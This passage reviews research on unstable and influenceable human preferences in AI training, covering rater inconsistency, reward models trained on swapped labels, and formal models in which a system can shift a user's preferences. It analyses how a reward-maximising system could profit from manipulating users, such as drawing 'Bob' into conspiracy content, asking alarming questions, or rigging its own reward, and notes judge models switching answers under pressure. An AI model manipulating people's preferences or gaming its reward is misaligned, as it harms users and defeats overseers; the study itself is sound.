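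Using language models as judges doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 models, released up to 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the others between 4% and 33%. But the models could reread their earlier reasoning. When they had recorded only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still caught the error nearly every time. Mild pressure had a much larger effect. When someone correctly stated their choice but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

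### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how much harm unnoticed label changes could do, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. One reward model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion.

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap had halved with 16% of the labels swapped, and for the larger model, with 33% swapped.

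The Bradley–Terry formula explains why swapped labels can shrink the score gap between two answers without changing accuracy. Suppose 73% of people prefer one answer, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If a random 20% of labels are swapped, that answer's share falls to about 64% and the gap falls to 0.57. The preferred answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change, but the model predicts a much weaker preference than people have.

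Random swaps also do the least damage. When Wu instead swapped 30% of the labels by choosing the pairs with the clearest difference between the answers, the damage was limited, but choosing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal. This is worrying because people's answers are least stable when a decision is close, though Wu reversed every one of these close pairs, and ordinary wavering would reverse far fewer.

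Finally, Wu had the damaged reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used an undamaged reward model to judge their picks. When half the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than random. The damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement, but the rise is partly automatic, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first two.

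These tests show what effect wrong labels would have but don't estimate how many labels are wrong. Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### Raters who contradict themselves

While Wu altered labels artificially, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for existing instability in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. They found pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

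They sort ratings into four categories and recommend treating each differently:

| Category | What lies behind the rating | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading, a lapse of attention or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
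| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be fully settled | Train on it, and represent real disagreement |

To see how common each category is, they took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artefacts, the chatbot had repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored that reply 47 once and 1 the other time. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57% of these inconsistent cases, not 57% of all ratings.

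The classification rests mostly on judgments about the content, as with the greeting and the answer about Kanye West. It has no category for a rater who learned something, or whose preference changed, between the two ratings, so it can't detect an elicitation shift even if some of the 44 cases involve one.

It also can't detect raters who are consistent but understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Each can give the same scores every time they are asked, but averaging their scores would mix answers to different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest interviewing raters about what they think the criteria mean.

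PluriHarms compared prompts that were similar in meaning but worded differently. Across three pairs that it judged equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request sounds more like engineering, and the rater may have missed that it was just as dangerous. Because each person rated each version only once, the differences could come from the wording, a misunderstanding or a slip.

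**Which raters to keep.** Raters who contradicted themselves more than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, in addition to changing the amount of noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction, so averaging over more raters won't remove it. That seems right, but filtering out inconsistent raters doesn't necessarily leave raters who are closer to the truth. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who rates near the top of the scale has little room to vary, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Filtering might also exclude people who sincerely think most prompts are harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question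 whether filtering produces better reward models.

Some raters contradicted themselves even though they passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause. Demographic traits and political views did little to predict which raters would contradict themselves, so developers can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

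Asking people the same question many times is a stronger test of stability. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and made 60 choices in each. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

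The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. When a case was repeated, people gave the same answer more than 99% of the time if nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. On controversial cases, they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time across the studies. In the second study, all but 5 people changed their answer to at least one repeated case.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, by between one and five seconds on average. They also changed their answers more often when, judging by their other choices, they saw the two patients as nearly equal.

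The Bradley–Terry formula predicts unstable answers to repeated cases even from someone whose preference never changes. If a person favours one patient by a fixed gap of 1.8, they will choose that patient 86% of the time and the other 14%. The repeated cases are therefore evidence of unstable answers, but a stable, weak preference or indifference explains them at least as well as a changing preference does.

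Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models predicted the same choice for new pairs of patients. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, while those of models of two different people matched on 73%. Models fitted to a simulated person who always followed the same rule matched on 89%. The researchers concluded that the way people decide changes from one session to the next. But the simulated person never made mistakes, and occasional mistakes by real people would also have lowered the match rate, so the results don't show how much of the 9-point gap comes from changed priorities.

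In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs.

The follow-up adds some evidence that people's priorities really change. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). If priorities were fixed and answers merely noisy, the models should agree equally well whether the sessions were one day apart or ten.

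People with the most stable answers came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, the ones that mattered most to them, while people with the least stable answers kept using many and changed how much weight they gave to each. Those who came to rely on fewer characteristics might have been working out what they really think, or they might have been tired and taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to follow the change if people were working out their views and ignore it if they were tired, but that choices alone can't show which happened.

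Models trained on an individual's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the group with the least stable preferences than for the group with the most stable. For the least stable group, errors usually became more frequent as the training data got older, so a system that learned the priorities of someone in this group at the start of the fortnight would fit them less well by the end.

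The questions themselves may well have caused some of this. Few people have views about kidney allocation before a researcher asks, and going through hundreds of cases can lead them to form some. But everyone in both studies answered questions in every session they attended. Without a group that answered only at the beginning and the end, we cannot separate the effect of asking from the effect of time.

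### Changing the answers on purpose

Most of these researchers treat the influence of the question as a problem. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use it to make people choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Such an algorithm has to assume something about how people turn what they value into a choice. If people don't choose that way, the developer can change the algorithm or try to change how people choose.

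The experiments used a simple driving game in which a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose a person compares two short clips that start five moves from the goal. In the first, the car makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. In the second, it makes two moves straight toward the goal. The first car has scored −1 and the second −2, so someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first. But the first car is now seven moves from the goal, and at best it will finish 3 points behind the second. Someone who judges which car made better decisions will therefore prefer the second.

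Two people who both want a high final score can give opposite answers if one adds up the points so far and the other judges the quality of the decisions. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will infer the wrong preferences. Most RLHF systems assume that people add up the points so far, but earlier work by Knox and others found that judging the quality of decisions better describes what people do.

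The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen method. They displayed the relevant totals beside each clip, trained people in the method beforehand, or changed only the wording of the question. The first two brought people's choices close to the target method, whichever of the two methods it was. The new wording had a significant effect only for some methods in some settings. Training in one of the methods no longer worked when people had to apply that method to a new game, possibly because the exercise had worn them out.

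In this experiment the answers changed but the values did not, because the rules of the game fixed what counted as good. In the work on political opinions, by contrast, people's positions themselves changed. The experiment also means that an instruction to raters can decide which answer wins even when everyone is honest and nobody has changed their mind. Outside a game, there is no fixed score to confirm that people's values have stayed the same. Teaching someone to judge a chatbot by its long-term effects might help them express what they care about, or might change it.

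Even telling people what their answers are for can change how they answer. Treiman and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People rejected more unfair offers when they knew that their choices would train an AI system. They continued to do so when they came back a few days later and were no longer training anything, so the effect wasn't only a strategy of giving up money to teach the system to be fair. A habit could explain the later rejections as well as a new view of fairness could.

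## Which preferences to serve when they change

Suppose Nina's change is real and lasting. In March she wanted the health assistant's caution set at 5, and since the June question she has wanted 7. The developers could follow her earlier preference, her later one, or a compromise such as 6. Their choice also affects how the assistant will treat her, because a system that scores better when people want certain things can raise its score by changing what they want.

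*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then be content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

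### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. This consists of states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. Carroll's team extend this to a **dynamic reward MDP** by giving the person a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects their judgment of the system. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change the person as well as the world:

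$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action.

Any reward function can score any step, including steps where the person was in a different cognitive state. Nina in March can have a view about how the assistant should treat her in June, and vice versa. A situation is **normatively ambiguous** if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

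Making the person's preferences $\theta$ part of the state of the world, and using a single reward function that depends on them, does not avoid the choice of which preferences to serve. The natural reward function of this kind scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which already makes that choice.

The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods because current methods for learning rewards can't separate them from preferences. The model therefore doesn't distinguish learning from other kinds of change. Serving Nina's later preferences is easy to defend if she learned a fact and much harder if someone frightened her, but the equations could be the same in both cases.

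### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a believer, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
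| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he becomes a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. No policy can be best for both, so it is unclear which preferences a policy should serve.

Suppose the developers reward the system in real time, using the preferences Bob has at each step. Natural Bob scores the first act of influence at −100, and influenced Bob scores every later one at +100. Over $H$ steps, constant influence earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Whenever there are more than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to influence Bob from the start and never stop.

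Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because people click on what they want at that moment.

This result depends on the scores Bob gives. If influenced Bob scored everything at −100, the system would gain nothing by influencing him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for predictable settings with two possible preferences and a one-way change between them. If the system can get a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then influence is the best policy over a long enough period, because the accumulated gains eventually outweigh the one-time loss from causing the change.

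Training the system to look only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so only training the system to look further ahead discourages it. This is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

One could also accept the result and say Bob is better off as a believer, since he gives higher scores. This assumes that well-being adds up over time and that a point from influenced Bob is worth the same as a point from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

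### Lock-in

One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system now leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer when the developers learn his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest by chance, the system will draw him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this **reward lock-in**. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because Bob will still be locked in and will give the same answers each time.

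Both problems appear in a thought experiment based on a cooking game, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person comes to enjoy whichever job they do, but at first enjoys only carrying plates. A robot rewarded in real time could gain by blocking the plates until the person starts handling onions, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate, which gives the person more to enjoy. A robot that serves the person's initial preferences could gain by keeping the person away from the onions, so that they never learn to like handling them.

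Serving a person's initial preference doesn't always preserve it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

### Eight possible objectives

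Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Errs towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Leave alone | Influence |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Influence | Influence | Influence, more than any other |
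| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Lock-in, sometimes influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Influence | Influence in some cases |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Inaction |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, ignoring all later steps | Leave alone | Influence | Influence that pays off at once |
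| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Influence, if the designers choose badly |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Inaction |

Under the final objective, influencing Bob raises the score even if there is only one step, because he becomes a believer before he gives the score and awards 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, which they class as myopic because it scores one response at a time. Raters in RLHF judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can change them before they judge it.

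The last objective gets its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $R_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The system then picks a policy from this set that it can't improve for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

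For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies, since natural Bob objects to any influence. Doing nothing is also the only option that qualifies in many realistic cases. This is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. The designer also has to decide what doing nothing means. Researchers have compared the effects of social media with those of a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and a system could pass the test against one of these and fail it against another.

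### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

Many people would side with natural Bob, who opposes the conspiracy theories, and with energised Diana, who favours the nudges. No rule based only on the scores and on how preferences change can give both results, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

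The model leaves out what makes the two cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Adding a measure of accuracy would separate them, but an assistant that deals with hobbies, politics, religion and diet would need many such additions, and somebody would have to judge for each one which influences are legitimate. If we accept that judgment as unavoidable, the privileged objective makes it the most explicit of the eight, because its designers have to say whose preferences they chose.

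### When the system chooses the questions

An action in this model can be anything the system does, including asking a question. A system that chooses its own questions could therefore benefit from the answers those questions produce.

Suppose it is easier to be a good cautious assistant than a good direct one. Nina gives each consultation 9 points when she wants a caution setting of 7, and 6 points when she wants a setting of 5. The assistant can ask her a neutral question about caution, which leaves her at 5, or an alarming one, which moves her to 7 but annoys her and subtracts 5 points once. After one consultation, the neutral question has the higher total, 6 to 4. The alarming question is ahead by 13 to 12 after two consultations and by 85 to 60 after ten. Nina always answers honestly, and the assistant always gives her the setting she asks for.

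For a real system to learn this, several things have to be true:

1. The system chooses the questions or their wording.
2. Its training rewards it for the answers, or for how satisfied people are afterwards.
3. The wording moves answers in a predictable direction.
4. Some answers lead to higher rewards than others.
5. Training covers enough different wordings for the pattern to emerge.

Lasting change is necessary only if the reward comes later. If the reward depends on the answer itself, it is enough for Nina to construct a preference on the spot, even if she forgets it within a minute. There is little direct evidence that ordinary questions change preferences for long, so the short-lived version is more plausible.

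The system doesn't have to plan ahead, either. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Its developers keep retraining it on the results. If its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the long term. Developers who retrained a questioner this way on long-term user satisfaction could unintentionally produce one that asks the alarming question.

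*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses systems that learn their objective while pursuing it. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if what the system learns depends only on facts outside its control. It is *unriggable*, a weaker condition, if the system's actions can't shift what it learns on average. For example, suppose Nina is equally likely to want a cautious or a direct assistant. A system that chose between the two by tossing a coin instead of asking her wouldn't have rigged the process, since each objective would still be equally likely, but the objective would no longer depend on what she wants.

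If a process is riggable, a system may choose an option that is certain to score worse than an alternative under every objective it is considering. Suppose acting cautiously is worth 10 points if Nina wants caution and 0 if she wants directness, while acting directly is worth 2 if she wants directness and 0 otherwise. If she is equally likely to want either, asking a neutral question and following her answer scores 6 on average. A loaded question always produces the answer "cautious" but loses 1 point whichever she wants, so it scores 9, and the system chooses it. Asking the neutral question and then acting cautiously whatever she said would score 1 point more under both objectives. The system gives up that point to control which objective it is scored on.

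Systems that choose their own questions already exist. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot decides when to ask a person which of two actions they prefer, and tries to ask as few questions as possible. The model assumes that the person has a fixed, hidden reward function, which questions can reveal but not change. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a simple baseline in which a language model asks one question at a time, records the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, and passes them to another assistant. Such a system meets the first of the five conditions. It would meet the second only if developers also trained it on the answers or on the user's later satisfaction.

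The worry that a system will choose questions for the answers they would produce rests on theory for now, because no published study appears to have caught one doing so. Two studies offer the closest evidence. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded a question to suit a particular learning algorithm, the algorithm more often learned a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour, but the researchers, not the system, chose the wording. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models slant their advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral questions and least on public policy, but it studied advice rather than questions and didn't show that users' preferences changed.

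### Groups whose preferences evolve

A decision can also change the preferences of a whole group. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, take the example of MoveOn, an American campaigning organisation with more than five million members. Its staff choose a cause, the campaign changes what members think, and the staff then choose the next cause.

In this model, a state is a list of everyone's rankings, and an action is the choice of one alternative. Each person's ranking then changes with probabilities that depend on their current ranking and on the alternative chosen. A policy assigns an alternative to every possible list of rankings, so it is an aggregation rule in the usual sense. But the designer also specifies a reward and looks for the policy that yields the most reward over time. For example, the reward could be 1 whenever the group chooses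 an alternative that beats every other in a majority vote, and 0 otherwise.

The decision rule that earns the most reward may be a bad one. Carroll and colleagues point out that it might first choose something everyone dislikes if this will bring people's preferences into agreement later. Parkes and Procaccia deal with this by looking for the best rule that meets conditions from social choice theory, such as never choosing an alternative when everyone prefers the same other alternative.

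Finding that rule is hard because there are so many states. Ten people's rankings of three causes can form about 60 million combinations. If all ten change their minds in the same way, only the number of people with each ranking matters, which leaves 3,003 cases. Parkes and Procaccia prove that the calculation stays manageable for large groups if there are few alternatives and few types of people.

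The conditions don't prevent steering. Take again the three equal groups whose rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, produce a majority cycle. Suppose that choosing A would lead the third group to rank A first, while choosing B or C would change nobody's mind. A rule rewarded for consensus will choose A, although two-thirds of people currently prefer C to A. The rule passes the test because it never picks an option that everyone ranks below another. Parkes and Procaccia even allow a designer to reward only a favourite alternative, in which case the best rule would steer people towards it.

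They also take as given how people's preferences will change, and assume that the designer knows everyone's true ranking. They set aside whether people report their rankings honestly, because no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof.

### Successive selves as voters

One could treat March Nina and June Nina as two voters and combine their preferences with an ordinary aggregation rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people make their own decisions in a similar way, by maximising a weighted average of what their different selves value.

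The better policy then depends on the weights. If Bob's two selves count equally, each act of influence averages a score of 0 and each step of inaction averages −45, so the system should show him conspiracy content. Leaving him alone becomes the better policy once natural Bob has about 65% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make plans they never carry out.

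Successive selves also differ from voters because the system's actions determine which selves come to exist and for how long, and so can determine who gets a vote, whereas the result of an election doesn't determine who was entitled to vote in it. A rule that gave each self a vote for every day it lasted would let the system create its own majority by keeping Bob a believer.

Successive selves can't vote at the same time, either. The developers can ask March Nina, but they have to guess what a later Nina would say, and if they wait to ask her, their system may already have influenced her answer. However, the selves share one life. People routinely accept a burden now for a benefit later, as when they study for an exam, but burdening one person to benefit another needs a stronger justification. This gives some reason to allow more trade-offs between Nina's selves than between Nina and her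 neighbour.

A person's different selves could also exaggerate their preferences, as voters do. Over ten steps, natural Bob could stop the system from influencing him by scoring the first act of influence below −800. Influenced Bob could respond by scoring the later ones higher, and without a limit on the scores this would never end. Carroll and colleagues use this argument to answer critics who say that natural Bob should have reported how much he minds.

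### What people want to happen to their own preferences

People also have **meta-preferences**, which are preferences about how their preferences should change. Nina may want the assistant to tell her relevant facts but not to frighten her, whichever setting she ends up wanting. Meta-preferences could help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if Diana hopes to become someone who enjoys exercise and Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist.

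People may approve of a change in their preferences only because it has happened, so Pettigrew suggests requiring their approval both before and after the change. The condition of unambiguous desirability extends this test to policies with many steps.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give meta-preferences a larger role. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should aim to govern this influence. They call elicitation itself "an intervention in preference formation". Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences, and it also separates what the system does from the way it presents options and asks for input, which they assign to designers and institutions. The system then maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, using only policies that satisfy five constraints:

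| Constraint | Requirement | Example for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set people's short-term wants against their goals, identity and values | Don't exploit Nina's wish for quick reassurance if she values knowing the truth |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person should not regret how things went | Nina should still approve of the setting, and of how she came to want it |
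| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to those under a baseline policy | Don't move Nina far from where a neutral question would have left her |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors that affect preferences | Don't make Nina overestimate how often chatbots miss illnesses |
| Empowerment | When unsure what people want, keep their options open | Let Nina change the setting easily |

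Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as the final objective, since influenced Bob endorses everything that happened to him. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. With $\pi$ as the system's policy and $\pi_0$ as the baseline, it requires that

$$\sum_{t} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the average preferences under the two policies and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A separate limit applies to the distance at each step.

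The sum penalises lasting changes most. If a question moves Nina by 2 points for one month, it uses 2 units of the allowance, and if she stays there for a year, it uses 24. But the formula compares averages, so if preferences are positions on the dial, a policy equally likely to move Nina up or down by 2 points would use none of the allowance, even though it would always change her preference. Measuring how far each possible path departs from the baseline would count these changes.

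Kanwal and Tran sketch their model without testing it in an experiment, and leave others to choose the distances, limits and baseline. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not addiction, where leaving someone alone may preserve the harm. They also describe the five constraints as one possible set that reflects normative choices. The constraints therefore express the designers' view of how people's preferences ought to change, and Nina's meta-preferences might differ. She might welcome a large and rapid change of mind if the evidence justified it.

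### The regress objection

Meta-preferences can change too. A system could persuade Bob to believe conspiracy theories and also to be glad that it did. To judge whether the second change was acceptable, the developers would need to know whether and how Bob wants his meta-preferences to change, and that could change too. Asking Bob about any of these preferences could also change them, and the wording of the question could affect his answer.

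The economist David George has replied that most changes affect what people want but not what they want to want. A smoker who becomes addicted may still wish not to crave cigarettes, and this wish gives us a standard for judging the change. Even if this higher-order preference does change, George argues, we can still judge the change in what the person wants, as long as the two don't change together.

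This reply works well for Nina if the June question changed her setting but not her view that scary wording shouldn't sway her. It works badly for Bob, whose two levels of preference change together. Natural Bob doesn't want the system to influence him even if he were a believer, and influenced Bob wants it to continue even if he stops believing. The regress is therefore most troublesome when influence changes both levels, which is also when developers most need a standard. Finding out how often this happens would require measuring what people want and how they feel about changing, both before and after the influence.

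Developers could stop the regress by asking for people's meta-preferences at the start and sticking to them, as Alice wanted when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. This protects her from a system that wears her down, but it brings back lock-in at a higher level, because she could not relax the rule later even if she had good reasons to. A milder version would let her change the rule after a delay, or only when the assistant had not raised the subject. Respecting both the earlier and the later self is easier when people have agreed in advance to have their views tested, as they do when they join a discussion to reconsider them.

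## Deliberation, where changing minds is the purpose

People who take part in a deliberative poll know they may change their minds, and the organisers count the opinions they hold at the end. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. Most survey researchers try not to influence the people they question, but the organisers of a deliberative poll try to do so in ways that people on every side of an issue could accept.

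### Deliberative polls on AI

A typical poll has five steps:

1. Pollsters question a random, representative sample about a list of policy proposals.
2. Participants read a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group checks it for accuracy and balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator makes sure that everyone can speak, but doesn't steer the group towards any proposal or towards agreement.
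4. The groups put their questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the first survey again.

Often a control group answers both surveys without deliberating.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll that Meta ran with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Software moderated the video calls by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing and intervening when someone was uncivil.

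| Country | Think AI has a positive impact, before | After | Have used a chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

The arguments may have made people more positive, or the forum may have led some of them to try a chatbot for the first time. The control group of 1,108 people was included to show whether opinion would have changed anyway, but the comparison is imperfect. Only 39% of those invited to deliberate attended, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey, and the people who spent a weekend deliberating were probably more interested in the subject.

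Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants became more inclined to agree that AI agents make people more creative, and less inclined to agree that proactive agents are intrusive or that AI will make people feel less lonely. In 2023, agreement with almost the same claim about loneliness had risen in all four countries, in Germany from 31.3% to 38.9%. The countries and the technology were different, so both results could be right, but it would be a mistake to assume that every fair discussion would lead to the same considered opinion on AI and loneliness.

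More recent polls covered AI agents and regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final step. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, a month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law.

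### Disagreeing along the same line

Discussion often doesn't bring people to agree, though aggregation would be easier if it did. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion at least leads people to see the options as lying along one line, even if they still want different points on it.

Suppose three equal groups rank three answers to the headache question. A is direct, B is guarded, and C is B with a page of disclaimers. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B, so the majority preferences form a cycle. On a line from frank to cautious, the first two groups have single-peaked preferences. The third doesn't, because it ranks the most cautious answer first and the frankest second. If discussion persuades the third group that B suits it better than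 A, its ranking becomes C > B > A. B then beats each of the other answers by two to one, though the groups still have three different favourites.

List and colleagues measure how near a group is to this condition by

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. In the example, $S$ rises from ⅔, the lowest possible value for three options without ties, to 1.

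They calculated $S$ before and after discussion for 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, on subjects such as electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. On average, $S$ rose by 0.101. The increase depended on how much attention the issue had already received and on how much participants knew by the end, which the researchers could measure for ten of the issues.

| Public attention before the poll | Change in $S$, everyone | Change, better-informed half | Change, less-informed half |
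|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their tax revenue. Half the participants there discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the change on revenue sharing came during the session about it, which is good evidence that the event caused it.

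After the discussion, people agreed less about the best option on nine of the 13 issues, so they weren't simply drifting to the same favourite. But the option that beat all the others in majority votes changed on eight issues. A decision-maker who polled people before the discussion would therefore often have chosen a different option from one who polled them afterwards.

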